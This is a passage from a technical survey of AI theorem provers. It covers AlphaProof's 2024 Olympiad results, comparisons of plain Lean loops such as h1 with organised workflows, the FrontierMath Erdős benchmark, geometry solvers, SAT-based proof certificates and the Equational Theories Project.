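| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Test-time learning, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Test-time learning, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Searching 360 times as long raised the overall score by 10.5 points, but the gain was almost 23 points in number theory and only about 2 in combinatorics. In combinatorics, the network apparently doesn't generate the necessary steps at all, so searching longer with the same network helps little. Even after 500 TPU days of extra training, four out of five combinatorics problems remained unsolved.

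On 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, overall scores rose similarly, from 27.9% with the shortest search to 39.4% with the longer one and 56.1% with the most test-time learning.

It is harder to say how much of the later improvement comes from learning. Hubert and colleagues compare test-time learning at 50 TPU days with searches of 12 TPU hours, which use a hundredth of the computing. On formal-imo, each doubling of the search had added about 1.2 points. If that rate continued, search alone would reach about 52% after 50 TPU days and 56% after 500, each only about 2 points below the score with learning. The gains from search may well level off before then, as the combinatorics results suggest, but showing this would require a comparison using equal amounts of computing.

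People who build provers also disagreed about the tree search. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a thread on the Lean community's forum, one participant quoted Stanislas Polu, who had worked on earlier provers at OpenAI. Polu had tried hard to make tree search useful, but was never convinced that it beat sampling proofs directly and retraining on the successes. Jason Rute, another participant, replied that in tests of an earlier prover from Meta, learning from tree search had been much faster than the simpler method. The AlphaProof experiments vary the amount of search and training but not the search rule, so they do not show which method is better.

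The network's initial training data may also have included text about past IMO problems, although Hubert and colleagues removed all Lean code from that data. Testing on a new competition avoids this doubt.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Before the organizers released the 2024 problems, Hubert and colleagues stopped the main training and finalized all the settings. Lean experts then translated five of the six problems by hand. The judges had agreed to the manual translation beforehand because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve a formal problem. The remaining problem, P4, was in geometry and went to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2.

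Four of the five translated problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. The experts left the answer blank, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, proposed 500 answers for each problem. The correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then tried for up to ten minutes to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to P1, 98% of those to P2 and 7% of those to P6.

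The differences follow from what a disproof has to show. P1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, n divides the sum of α, 2α and so on up to nα, with each term rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. The guess "all integers" fails for α = 1 and n = 2, because the sum is 3, which is not divisible by 2. Most wrong guesses have a small counterexample like this, which a short search can find.

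P6 concerns functions f on the rational numbers that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. It asks for the smallest number c such that f(r) + f(−r) never takes more than c different values, and the answer is 2. To refute the guess 3, AlphaProof has to prove that there are never more than two values, which is the hard part of the problem. Even refuting 100 requires proving some smaller limit for all such functions. So the ten-minute searches failed to refute 93% of the wrong answers.

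With the right answers in place, AlphaProof proved P1, P2 and P6, each after two to three days of test-time learning. The task in P2 is to find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a is the same for all large n. The answer is a = b = 1, and the proof depends on one good idea, which is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1.

Neither a nor b has a factor in common with ab + 1, so by Euler's theorem there is a power k for which a^k and b^k both leave remainder 1 when divided by ab + 1. If n is large and one less than a multiple of k, then a · a^n leaves remainder 1. So does a · (−b), because ab is one less than ab + 1. Cancelling a shows that a^n and −b leave the same remainder, so ab + 1 divides a^n + b. By symmetry it also divides b^n + a, and therefore it divides g. If n is instead a large multiple of k, then a^n + b leaves the same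 remainder as 1 + b. Since ab + 1 divides g and g divides a^n + b, ab + 1 must divide b + 1. That is possible only if a = 1, and in the same way b = 1.

According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a 2025 blog post, AlphaProof's proof takes essentially this route. The expression ab + 1 appears nowhere in the problem, so the proposer had to invent it. When given the idea as a hint, o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that had failed without it, also produced a valid informal proof.

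The formal proof is odd in other ways. Floris van Doorn pointed out in Wieser's thread that it begins with an induction on the number 12, with the whole argument in the base case and the other case trivial. The penalty for each tactic discourages such detours, but the search stops at the first complete proof, even if it is untidy. A reader in a later thread, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), noticed that the Nature paper's chart of benchmark results marks P2 as unsolved. The benchmark run may have missed a proof that the competition run found, so luck may also play a part.

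P6 was the hardest problem of the year, and only five contestants solved it. Human solutions prove general facts about f, for example that it never takes the same value twice. *AlphaProof and the IMO* finds no such facts in AlphaProof's proof, which repeatedly applies the equations and works through a very long list of cases. Such a proof still passes the kernel's check, but it gives a reader little idea of why the theorem is true.

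Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all three proofs full marks. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that the geometry problem brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one below the gold-medal threshold. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, remarked in Wieser's thread that the students would also have solved far more problems if given three days.

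AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems, P3 and P5. In P5 a snail must cross a grid of hidden monsters, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that always suffices. People find the idea of a strategy natural, but in Lean someone has to define it as a function from everything the snail has learned so far to its next path. The experts still had no correct translation at the end of the first day. P3 is about a sequence in which each new term counts how often the previous term has already appeared. It is easy to state, but *AlphaProof and the IMO* argues that solvers must invent their own way of organizing the information, whereas in P6 they can always apply the given equations again. Two problems are weak evidence for that explanation, though the low combinatorics scores on formal-imo fit it.

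Myers later wrote complete Lean proofs of both problems, so Lean itself was not the obstacle. The P5 proof was longer than any earlier IMO proof in Mathlib's archive, and the P3 proof was longer still.

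## How much organised search do newer provers need?

AlphaProof writes a proof one tactic at a time, and a program outside the network decides which partial proof to extend next. In most newer provers, a general-purpose language model writes many lines of Lean at once. These systems differ in how much of the search the surrounding program leaves to the model.

Some provers impose a workflow in which a program makes the model plan the proof, splits the plan into lemmas and assigns them to separate provers. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems this way. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle combines a tree search, guided by a model trained for that purpose, with a pipeline that reasons in ordinary language. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes the informal part as supplying lemmas. Goedel-Architect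 draws up a blueprint, a graph of which lemmas depend on which, and has separate agents prove them. It can revise the blueprint up to 16 times in one attempt.

The alternative to organised search is a plain loop in which a model writes Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. The model can still plan or introduce lemmas, but the loop doesn't require it to.

Splitting a long proof into good lemmas can eliminate almost all of the search, as in the earlier 20-step example. A workflow makes the model try this, while a plain loop leaves that to the model.

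### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tests both designs on open problems. Its system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file in which `sorry` stands in for the proof. In the basic version, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, and Lean compiles it after each edit and returns any errors. If the proof is still incomplete at the end of a session, the model adds a comment with lessons from the session, and the next session continues from that file. Several copies of this loop can run in parallel without sharing anything, and they all stop when one finds a proof.

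The full version adds organised search in two ways. First, the copies share a database of unfinished proofs. Lean can check whether an unfinished proof compiles, but not how promising it is, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks the proofs seven at a time. The rankings produce chess-style ratings. A rule similar to AlphaProof's then picks which proof to work on next, favouring those with high ratings and few earlier tries. Second, the model can send single lemmas to AlphaProof, which runs a short search and returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.

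The test problems came from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of questions that others have since catalogued. In Problem 125, for example, A is the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B is the set that do so in base 4. The problem asks whether the sums a + b make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, for every large N. A has roughly N^0.63 members below N and B has roughly N^0.5, which gives about N^1.13 pairs. That is more than enough to produce every number up to N, but it doesn't settle the question because different pairs can have the same sum.

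In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues report, AlphaProof proved the routine lemmas but failed on the one that contained the main difficulty. Gemini then split that lemma into pieces. One was to find powers of 3 and 4 that lie close together, and another was to deal with the gaps between sums at those scales. AlphaProof proved the pieces, which showed that the answer to the mathematical question is no.

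The full version ran on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean and resolved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. That price leaves out the searches on the other 344. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, and they consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. (Thomas Bloom runs the website that catalogues the Erdős problems.)

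Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the basic version 100 attempts at each of the same nine statements, and it proved all nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on problem 125 and one other hard problem, but cost about twice as much as the basic version on the others they examined. The test favors the full version because it used only statements that the full version had already proved. Nobody ran the basic version on the other 344 statements, where it might have found proofs that the full version missed.

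AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none of the nine. The basic loop solved all nine with Gemini 3.1 Pro but none with smaller Gemini models.

The failures show a limit of splitting a theorem into lemmas. The full version often put all the difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other cases it relied on lemmas that it described as known results but that did not exist.

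### The loop in h1

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, a paper from Meta, made a more direct comparison. They suspected that workflows looked good mainly because their designers had tested them with stronger models and larger budgets, or against weak simple loops. Their own loop works like this:

1. The model receives the theorem, the current Lean file and a summary of earlier work.
2. It edits part of the file. Lean compiles every edit and returns the errors and the remaining goals. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code.
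3. The model submits the file when it thinks the proof is complete. If it reaches a limit on the number of turns, the program submits the file anyway.
4. A separate validator checks that the statement is unchanged, that the proof uses no extra axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.
5. If the validator rejects the file, a second call to a language model condenses the session into a new summary, and the loop starts again.

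A single agent works on each problem, and the loop ends when the validator accepts a proof or the money runs out. The program doesn't keep a tree of partial proofs, rank sketches, require a plan or assign lemmas.

The instructions do strongly emphasize persistence. They tell the model not to stop just because a problem is open. They also tell the summarizer to record the exact obstacle and leave out any remark that the task is impossible, because the next session would treat it as fact. One run went through 1,123 summaries before it succeeded, and another took 95 hours.

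With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, with one run per problem and an average cost of about $9. It solved the remaining two with eight more attempts at each, after the benchmark's maintainers had corrected the statement of one.

FC100-solved is a harder benchmark of 100 research-level statements whose informal solutions are already known. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved 78 of them, against 50 for AlphaProof. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a 2026 frontier model and AlphaProof's network is much smaller, so this gap is weak evidence about loops versus tree search. The cheaper runs are more informative. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, and a limit of about 30 cents per problem, h1 matched AlphaProof's 50. Any of these models may also have seen the informal solutions in training.

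Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 targets that a public collection of Lean conjectures listed as open, and settled eight. These were variants of two Erdős problems, three conjectures about integer sequences, two about graphs, and the existence of a certain quantum state. The two graph conjectures first needed corrections to their Lean statements.

### Comparisons with the same model

The table shows tests in which h1 and a workflow used the same main model. MerLean is a prover that splits theorems recursively. Costs in the first row are averages over all problems, and costs in the other rows are averages over successes.

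| Model and test | Workflow | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, PutnamBench | Goedel-Architect, best of four attempts: 597 of 672, $1.47 | One attempt: 598 of 672, $1.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, five Erdős statements | Full AlphaProof Nexus: 76% of attempts, $317 | 82.5% of attempts, $121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same five plus problem 125 | Full AlphaProof Nexus: 71.7% of attempts | 68.8% of attempts |
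| Claude Opus 4.7, 23 graduate-level theorems | MerLean: 10 solved, $118 | 9 solved, $44 |

Moalla and colleagues feature the second row, which leaves out problem 125. All 16 h1 attempts at that problem ended in Lean timeouts, so h1 has no cost per success there. Moalla and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the Lean interface. They may be right, but full Nexus solved the problem in half its attempts. With problem 125 included, the two systems succeed about equally often.

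MerLean proved its extra theorem, which is from group theory, in a little over three hours, using a plan of 32 parts. Eleven h1 attempts with the same model failed and cost $6,000 in total. When Moalla and colleagues switched h1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved the theorem. They expect such gaps to keep shrinking as newer models learn the strategies that workflows now prescribe, though they grant that MerLean would probably improve with a newer model too.

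Changing the model can matter more than any difference in the table. h1 solved seven of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition with Claude Opus 4.5 and all 12 with GPT-5.2. Budgets are also hard to compare across papers because an "attempt" has no standard size. One attempt by Goedel-Architect can include 16 revisions of a whole proof plan, while one attempt by another prover, AxProverBase, is a loop of 50 rounds.

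### Why the interface to Lean matters

AxProverBase is also a plain loop, yet it does far worse than h1. With Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems, and h1 solved 69. After each round of errors, AxProverBase has the model rewrite the whole proof, whereas h1 changes one part of the file and keeps the rest. A full rewrite has to get every line right at once, so it is close to a fresh attempt, where the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting each line right.

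Some of the waste came from simple import errors. In 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations, Lean stopped at a line that tried to import a missing library file. This can't happen in h1, because the file already imports all of Mathlib. On one problem from 1972, AxProverBase used up its $20 over 287 compilations, 175 of which failed on imports. The same model in h1 solved it with 20 edits, for 15 cents.

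Looking things up also helps a lot. Without the search tools, scratch area and definition lookup, h1 solved 49 of the 100 problems instead of 69. Adding back any one search tool, or the scratch area alone, recovered most of the difference.

The loop also needs a rule for when to clear the model's working text and continue from a summary. On the same problems, clearing it after every turn gave 50 solutions, clearing it every ten turns gave 72, and clearing it every 200 turns gave 60. Frequent clearing throws away useful context and raises costs, since rereading stored text is cheap. But models perform worse when the text gets very long.

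Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems at a lower average cost when it thought longer before each edit. At low reasoning effort, it solved 89 of the 100 problems at an average of $20.63. At high effort, it solved 99 at an average of $5.34, with far fewer compilations. Better guesses reduced the number of checks, as they did in AlphaProof.

Results from a general coding agent show how much a prover's success depends on continuing to work. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems. With h1's instructions and Lean tools it solved 73, and h1 itself solved 83. Claude Code could end a session without a valid proof or repeat itself, and on one problem it submitted the same file 170 times.

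### What feedback and organisation still add

Even a strong model still seems to need a checker. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write complete proofs of the 2025 Putnam problems without feedback from Lean. It solved none of the 12, even with 128 attempts at each. In h1, the same model solved all 12 with a single run per problem. The two tests were not matched for cost and may have used different Lean statements, but these differences probably don't explain such a wide gap.

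Whether feedback helps depends on how well the model can use it. On 30 of the easier problems in a new olympiad benchmark, Gemini's score rose from 20% with 128 attempts without feedback to 36.6% with one attempt and up to 20 revisions based on feedback. The score of Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specially for Lean, fell from 10% to 6.6% in the same comparison.

LEAP is a workflow, and its results are some of the best evidence for organisation. It stores lemmas in a shared graph, so each plan can use lemmas proved for the others. It solved 56.7% of the harder half of the same benchmark, compared with 40% for a version whose plans could not share lemmas. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it also proved all nine of the Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, including problem 125, which the same model failed to prove in h1. However, Kung and colleagues did not compare LEAP with a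 long plain loop, since twenty revisions is few compared with an h1 run.

Some parts of an organised search correct problems that other parts cause. In LEAP, a second model reviews each proposed set of lemmas. Without this reviewer, LEAP failed eight times on the hardest of the 2025 Putnam problems, and in one case it kept proposing a lemma identical to the statement it was trying to prove. The single h1 run that solved all 12 problems had no such reviewer, but it also had no rule requiring the model to propose lemmas.

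Workflows may help more when the budget is small. In *OpenProver*, Kripner and Straka (2026) compared a workflow, in which a planner directs workers and reviewers, with one continuous conversation. Each had 100,000 tokens per problem. On 185 undergraduate theorems, the workflow raised the score from 36.8% to 57.3% with Kimi K2.5, and from 21.1% to 28.1% with Leanstral. The conversation allowed unlimited calls to Lean but had no summaries or fresh starts. In one of the h1 tests, the model wrote more than 600,000 tokens per problem on average, so a loop like that would have been cut off early on OpenProver's budget.

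Strong models now do much of the planning that earlier programs did for them, at least for theorems that fit in one file. The search now happens within a long run, where the model tries an approach and switches to another when Lean rejects it. This can cost thousands of dollars and produce hundreds of rejected drafts, so people may disagree about whether to call it "simple".

Organising the search can also make it faster. Numina-Lean-Agent, a multi-model workflow, solved the 12 Putnam problems in a total of 3,889 minutes, while h1 with GPT-5.2 took 9,636. Moalla and colleagues note that about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. One agent working on one file could not have finished a job that large in a reasonable time.

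### FrontierMath Erdős

Most of these tests use problems with known solutions, or open problems that happened to have a Lean statement. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős because they seemed the hardest and most interesting of the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove the Lean statement, and its answer counts if it passes Comparator, a checking program from Lean's developers.

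Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no network connection but can use a local library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It can also delegate to copies of itself and keep a task list. In an earlier test on conjectures about integer sequences, neither the library nor these organising tools made any difference to accuracy compared with a basic loop. Adamczewski and Bloom included them in case future models make better use of them.

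A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1. All five worked in the same agent, so the difference comes from the model. GPT-6 Astra also had the highest score that September on Epoch's index of mathematical ability, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. GPT-5.6 Sol had, however, settled eight open targets in h1. The agent and budget were different there, but so were the problems, and many open conjectures have had little attention.

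A third solution cost $405, and it could exceed the $300 limit only because the agent had metered the model at about half its eventual price. It solved Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and which is about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of 2 have this property, and with n of them the largest is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that no other set of n numbers could lower the largest number by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by constructing sets that beat any constant factor.

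Repeated attempts suggest that the two successes in 68 were not luck. GPT-6 Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and the other in all four. With larger budgets and some changes to the agent, it also resolved problem 1 again and two more conjectures, each in one attempt out of three. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Altogether, the five solutions cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

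*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved as of October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The page counts solutions by anyone, at any cost and with any method, so the 17 are not comparable with the 3%.

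## Where does mechanical search do better than learned guessing?

All the provers described so far get their steps from a learned model. For some kinds of problem, a program with fixed rules and no training does as well or better. It often needs much less computing power, and it sometimes finds proofs that learned systems miss.

### Adding points to a diagram

Plane geometry is a good place to compare the two approaches because several groups have tested their methods on the same 30 IMO problems. (AlphaProof left this subject to another system. Hubert and colleagues explain that Mathlib then lacked incircles, congruence and other basic geometry, so it was impractical even to state many of the problems in Lean.)

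*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the 30 problems along with AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that joins a language model to a deduction engine. One part of the engine applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The other writes equal angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and solves them to find more equalities. The two parts exchange results until neither finds anything new, which takes from a few seconds to a few minutes.

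The engine finds facts only about points that are already in the diagram, and many proofs need an extra point. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If D is the midpoint of BC, then the triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so their angles match. But D isn't in the original diagram, and one could add infinitely many other points.

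AlphaGeometry runs its deduction engine first. If the engine doesn't reach the goal, the language model proposes a new point, such as the midpoint of BC, and the engine runs again with that point in the diagram. This repeats for up to 16 rounds, and the search keeps the 512 most promising sets of points at each round.

The model learned to suggest extra points without any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine deduce facts from them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof used. Any proof that used a point not mentioned in the statement became an example of a useful extra point. About 9 million of the 100 million training proofs used such a point.

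Two later papers tried the same problems without a learned model. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) used an algebraic method that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used HAGeo, a method that chooses the extra points at random or by simple rules.

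| Method | Solved out of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction rules only | 7 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine, with points from GPT-4 | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine, with points from hand-written heuristics | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
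| Wu's method or the engine | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Wu's method or AlphaGeometry | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| A faster engine | 15 | Duan and colleagues |
| Faster engine, with random points | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

In the first five rows, learned guessing seemed clearly better. The engine solved 14 problems alone and 25 with the model's points. With hand-written heuristics instead, it solved only 18, even using 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when it was trained on a fifth of the data, or when its search kept only 8 sets of points instead of 512.

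Wu's method turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. For example, to prove that the angle in a semicircle is a right angle, we can put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third point at (x, y). This point is on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0. The lines from it to the two ends are perpendicular if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which multiplies out to the same equation, so the theorem is true. Harder problems produce many equations, and Wu's method eliminates their variables one at a time by polynomial division. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps in degenerate cases (such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line), which the method lists.

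In principle this method settles every problem in the set, but the polynomials can become enormous. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues raised this to 15, using an ordinary laptop that solved 14 of them within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. Their software could not express four of the problems, and the laptop ran out of memory on the remaining 11. Two of the 15 were among the five that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, so together the two methods solve 27.

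HAGeo draws the diagram with numerical coordinates and looks for coincidences. For example, if the altitudes of a triangle ABC meet at H, the midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides, so HAGeo lists that midpoint as a candidate. It picks candidates at random for six rounds, runs the engine, and starts again with other points if the engine finds no proof. It needs no graphics processors, whereas AlphaGeometry uses them to run its language model.

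The average time needed to find a proof helps explain the success of random points. If each attempt takes c seconds and succeeds with probability p, that time is c/p seconds. A learned model shortens it by raising p, and a faster engine does so by lowering c. On the same machine, Duan and colleagues' engine averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, and AlphaGeometry's averaged 42.77. At those speeds, a random set of points can be 24 times less likely to work than a learned one and still lead to a proof equally soon.

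Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings. With 2,048 attempts at each problem, random points solved 204 and HAGeo solved 263. Both used the same engine, so the gap of 59 problems comes from choosing better points. AlphaGeometry solved 177, but it used its own slower engine and kept only 16 sets of points, so its score is a weaker measure of how good its guesses were. Fast attempts don't help when p is close to zero. On the 22 hardest problems, random points failed every time even with 8,192 attempts at each, while HAGeo solved two.

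A learned model can use a fast engine too. AlphaGeometry 2 combines several language models with a faster engine than its predecessor's, and according to Duan and colleagues it solves all 30 problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the system solves 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version. This test is harder because the 30 problems exclude those the first version could not express.

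AlphaGeometry's engine is not a small trusted kernel like Lean's. Duan and colleagues found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs is wrong because a step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. This correction lowers AlphaGeometry's score to 24, one below the score from adding points at random.

### Splitting a finite problem into cases

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula made of yes-or-no variables and looks for values that make it true. Many questions about finite objects fit this form. One is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled it in 2016 by showing that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

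There are 2^7825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, or about 10^2355. A solver doesn't have to try each one, because it can work out what each choice forces. Suppose it has coloured 3 and 4 red, and 12 and 13 blue. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the number 5 must be blue. But 5² + 12² = 13², so 5 must also be red. The solver records that 3, 4, 12 and 13 can't have these colours together, which rules out a sixteenth of all colourings at once.

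For a problem this large, Heule and colleagues used a method called cube-and-conquer. One program fixed the colours of a few well-chosen numbers in every possible way, and split a case again if it still looked hard. This produced about a million cases, which ordinary SAT solvers solved in parallel. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

If a colouring exists, the solver can print it for anyone to check. To show that none exists, it prints every condition it has learned, in order. A much simpler program can check each condition by assuming that it fails, following the forced values and confirming that they lead to a contradiction, as they did for 3, 4, 12 and 13. Nothing can satisfy the last condition on the list. The full certificate for the Pythagorean triples was almost 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes.

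A certificate of this kind is only about the formula, so someone still has to show that the formula expresses the original problem. This took considerable work for the empty hexagon number, which is the smallest number of points in the plane, with no three on a line, that guarantees that six of them form a convex hexagon with no other point inside it. Mark Overmars had found 29 points with no such hexagon. In 2024 Heule and Manfred Scheucher proved that 30 points always contain one, using 17,300 hours of processor time.

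There are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, so a solver can't search them directly. The formula records only whether each set of three points, taken from left to right, turns clockwise or anticlockwise. There are 4,060 such sets, and their directions determine whether an empty hexagon exists. Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues proved in Lean that this translation is correct. Their Lean proof takes it as an axiom that the formula has no solutions. The solver's huge certificate for that claim was checked by a separate, formally verified program, not by Lean's kernel.

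In *A Kernel-Checked Exclusion Certificate for Erdős Problem 647*, Mian and Siddique (2026) used Lean's kernel to check an entire search that was not done by a SAT solver. The problem is to determine whether any n above 24 satisfies m + d(m) ≤ n + 2 for every positive integer m < n, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m. One value of m can rule out several values of n. For instance, 24 has 8 divisors, and 24 + 8 = 32 exceeds n + 2 for n = 25 to 29. Similarly, 28 has 6 divisors and rules out n = 30 and 31, and 30 has 8 divisors and rules out n = 32 to 35.

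Mian and Siddique continued this chain to a billion, using 6,685,922 values of m. Their program found the chain in about five minutes by always choosing the value that reached furthest. To simplify the kernel's work, the certificate lists only the prime factors of m below 1,024. In the first version, the chain stopped at 69,030,671. The best available m was 69,030,650 = 2 × 5² × 13 × 61 × 1741, which has 48 divisors. Leaving out the factor 1741 reduces the count to 24, just too few to rule out the next n. They fixed this by doubling the count whenever a factor greater than 1 remains after dividing out the small primes.

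Searches outside a proof kernel have reached about 9 × 10^18 without finding a solution. The checked certificate can't go nearly as far, because its length grows almost sevenfold each time the range grows tenfold. It also doesn't cover numbers beyond its range. In January 2026 someone claimed to have solved the whole problem by a similar argument, assuming that the chain never breaks. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that this assumption is unproven and probably false.

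### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in September 2024, studies algebraic laws on magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one. The operation need not follow any familiar rule, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws, those that use ◇ at most four times, and set out to determine for every pair whether the first law implies the second. This gives 22,028,942 questions.

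It is sometimes easy to tell whether one law implies another. If x = x ◇ y always holds, then x = x ◇ x follows by taking y to be x. But the law x ◇ x = x does not imply x ◇ y = y ◇ x. A counterexample is the set {0, 1} with an operation that always returns its first input, so 0 ◇ 1 is 0 and 1 ◇ 0 is 1.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner et al., 2025) reports that the project had answered every question by April 14, 2025, with a Lean proof behind each answer. About 37% of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, and the rest follow from them, because A implies C whenever A implies B and B implies C. Automated theorem provers supplied nearly all of the direct proofs. To prove that one law implies another, a typical prover, Vampire, assumes that the first holds and the second fails, then derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. An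 older prover, Prover9, can find everything a law implies within a second for all but a few of the 4,694 laws.

These provers are large programs that may contain bugs, so the project's contributors wrote scripts that rebuild each proof in Lean from the steps the prover recorded. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) reuses those tools for semigroups, which are magmas whose operation is associative.

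Refuting an implication requires a magma where the first law holds and the second fails. There are only 16 operations on two elements and 19,683 on three, so a computer can try them all. Operations of the form x ◇ y = ax + by refuted many more implications. For these, each side of a law simplifies to a sum like 3x + 2y, and the program only has to compare the coefficients. Methods like these quickly settled the vast majority of the false implications, but perhaps two dozen needed delicate, individual constructions. The hardest took several months, and its Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long.

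Language models contributed little. They helped write the project's websites and autocomplete some Lean code. ChatGPT once guessed a set of simplification rules for one of the laws, and once contributors verified the set, it settled every implication from that law. On the difficult cases, Bolan and colleagues found that the models suggested nothing useful that people had not already thought of. Some participants had hoped language models would generate many of the proofs, but the project largely stopped using them for this. The project used the public models of late 2024 and early 2025.

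Bolan and colleagues tried another kind of learned guess, which worked surprisingly well. They trained a small neural network on 60% of the answers to predict whether one law implies another, and it was right on 99.7% of the pairs it had not seen. When trained on only 1% of the answers, it was still right 99.3% of the time. But even at 99.7% accuracy, it would get about 66,000 of the 22 million pairs wrong, and it gives no proofs that would show which ones. Bolan and colleagues suggest using such predictions to decide whether a prover should look for a proof or a counterexample first.

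### Hammers

Everyday formal proofs are less uniform. A typical step follows from a few lemmas in Mathlib, and the hard part is finding them among the library's hundreds of thousands of declarations. An automated prover given every declaration would have far too many possible inferences to consider.

A hammer selects lemmas that look relevant to the goal, translates them and the goal into the language of an automated prover, and runs the prover. If the prover succeeds, the hammer rebuilds the proof inside the proof assistant, where the kernel checks it. The best known hammer is Isabelle's Sledgehammer.

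Learned models are well suited to selecting lemmas for a prover. The model can select more lemmas than the proof needs, because an irrelevant lemma only slows the prover down, while a missing one can make the proof impossible. In 2024 Maciej Mikuła and colleagues described Magnushammer, which selects Isabelle lemmas with a neural network and passes them to Isabelle's own tactics. It proved 59.5% of the theorems in a standard test, compared with 38.3% for Sledgehammer.

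Lean got its first general-purpose hammer in 2025, when Thomas Zhu and colleagues released LeanHammer. With their learned lemma selector, it proved 21% more goals than with earlier Lean selectors. The automated search was the same, so the gain came from giving it better lemmas.

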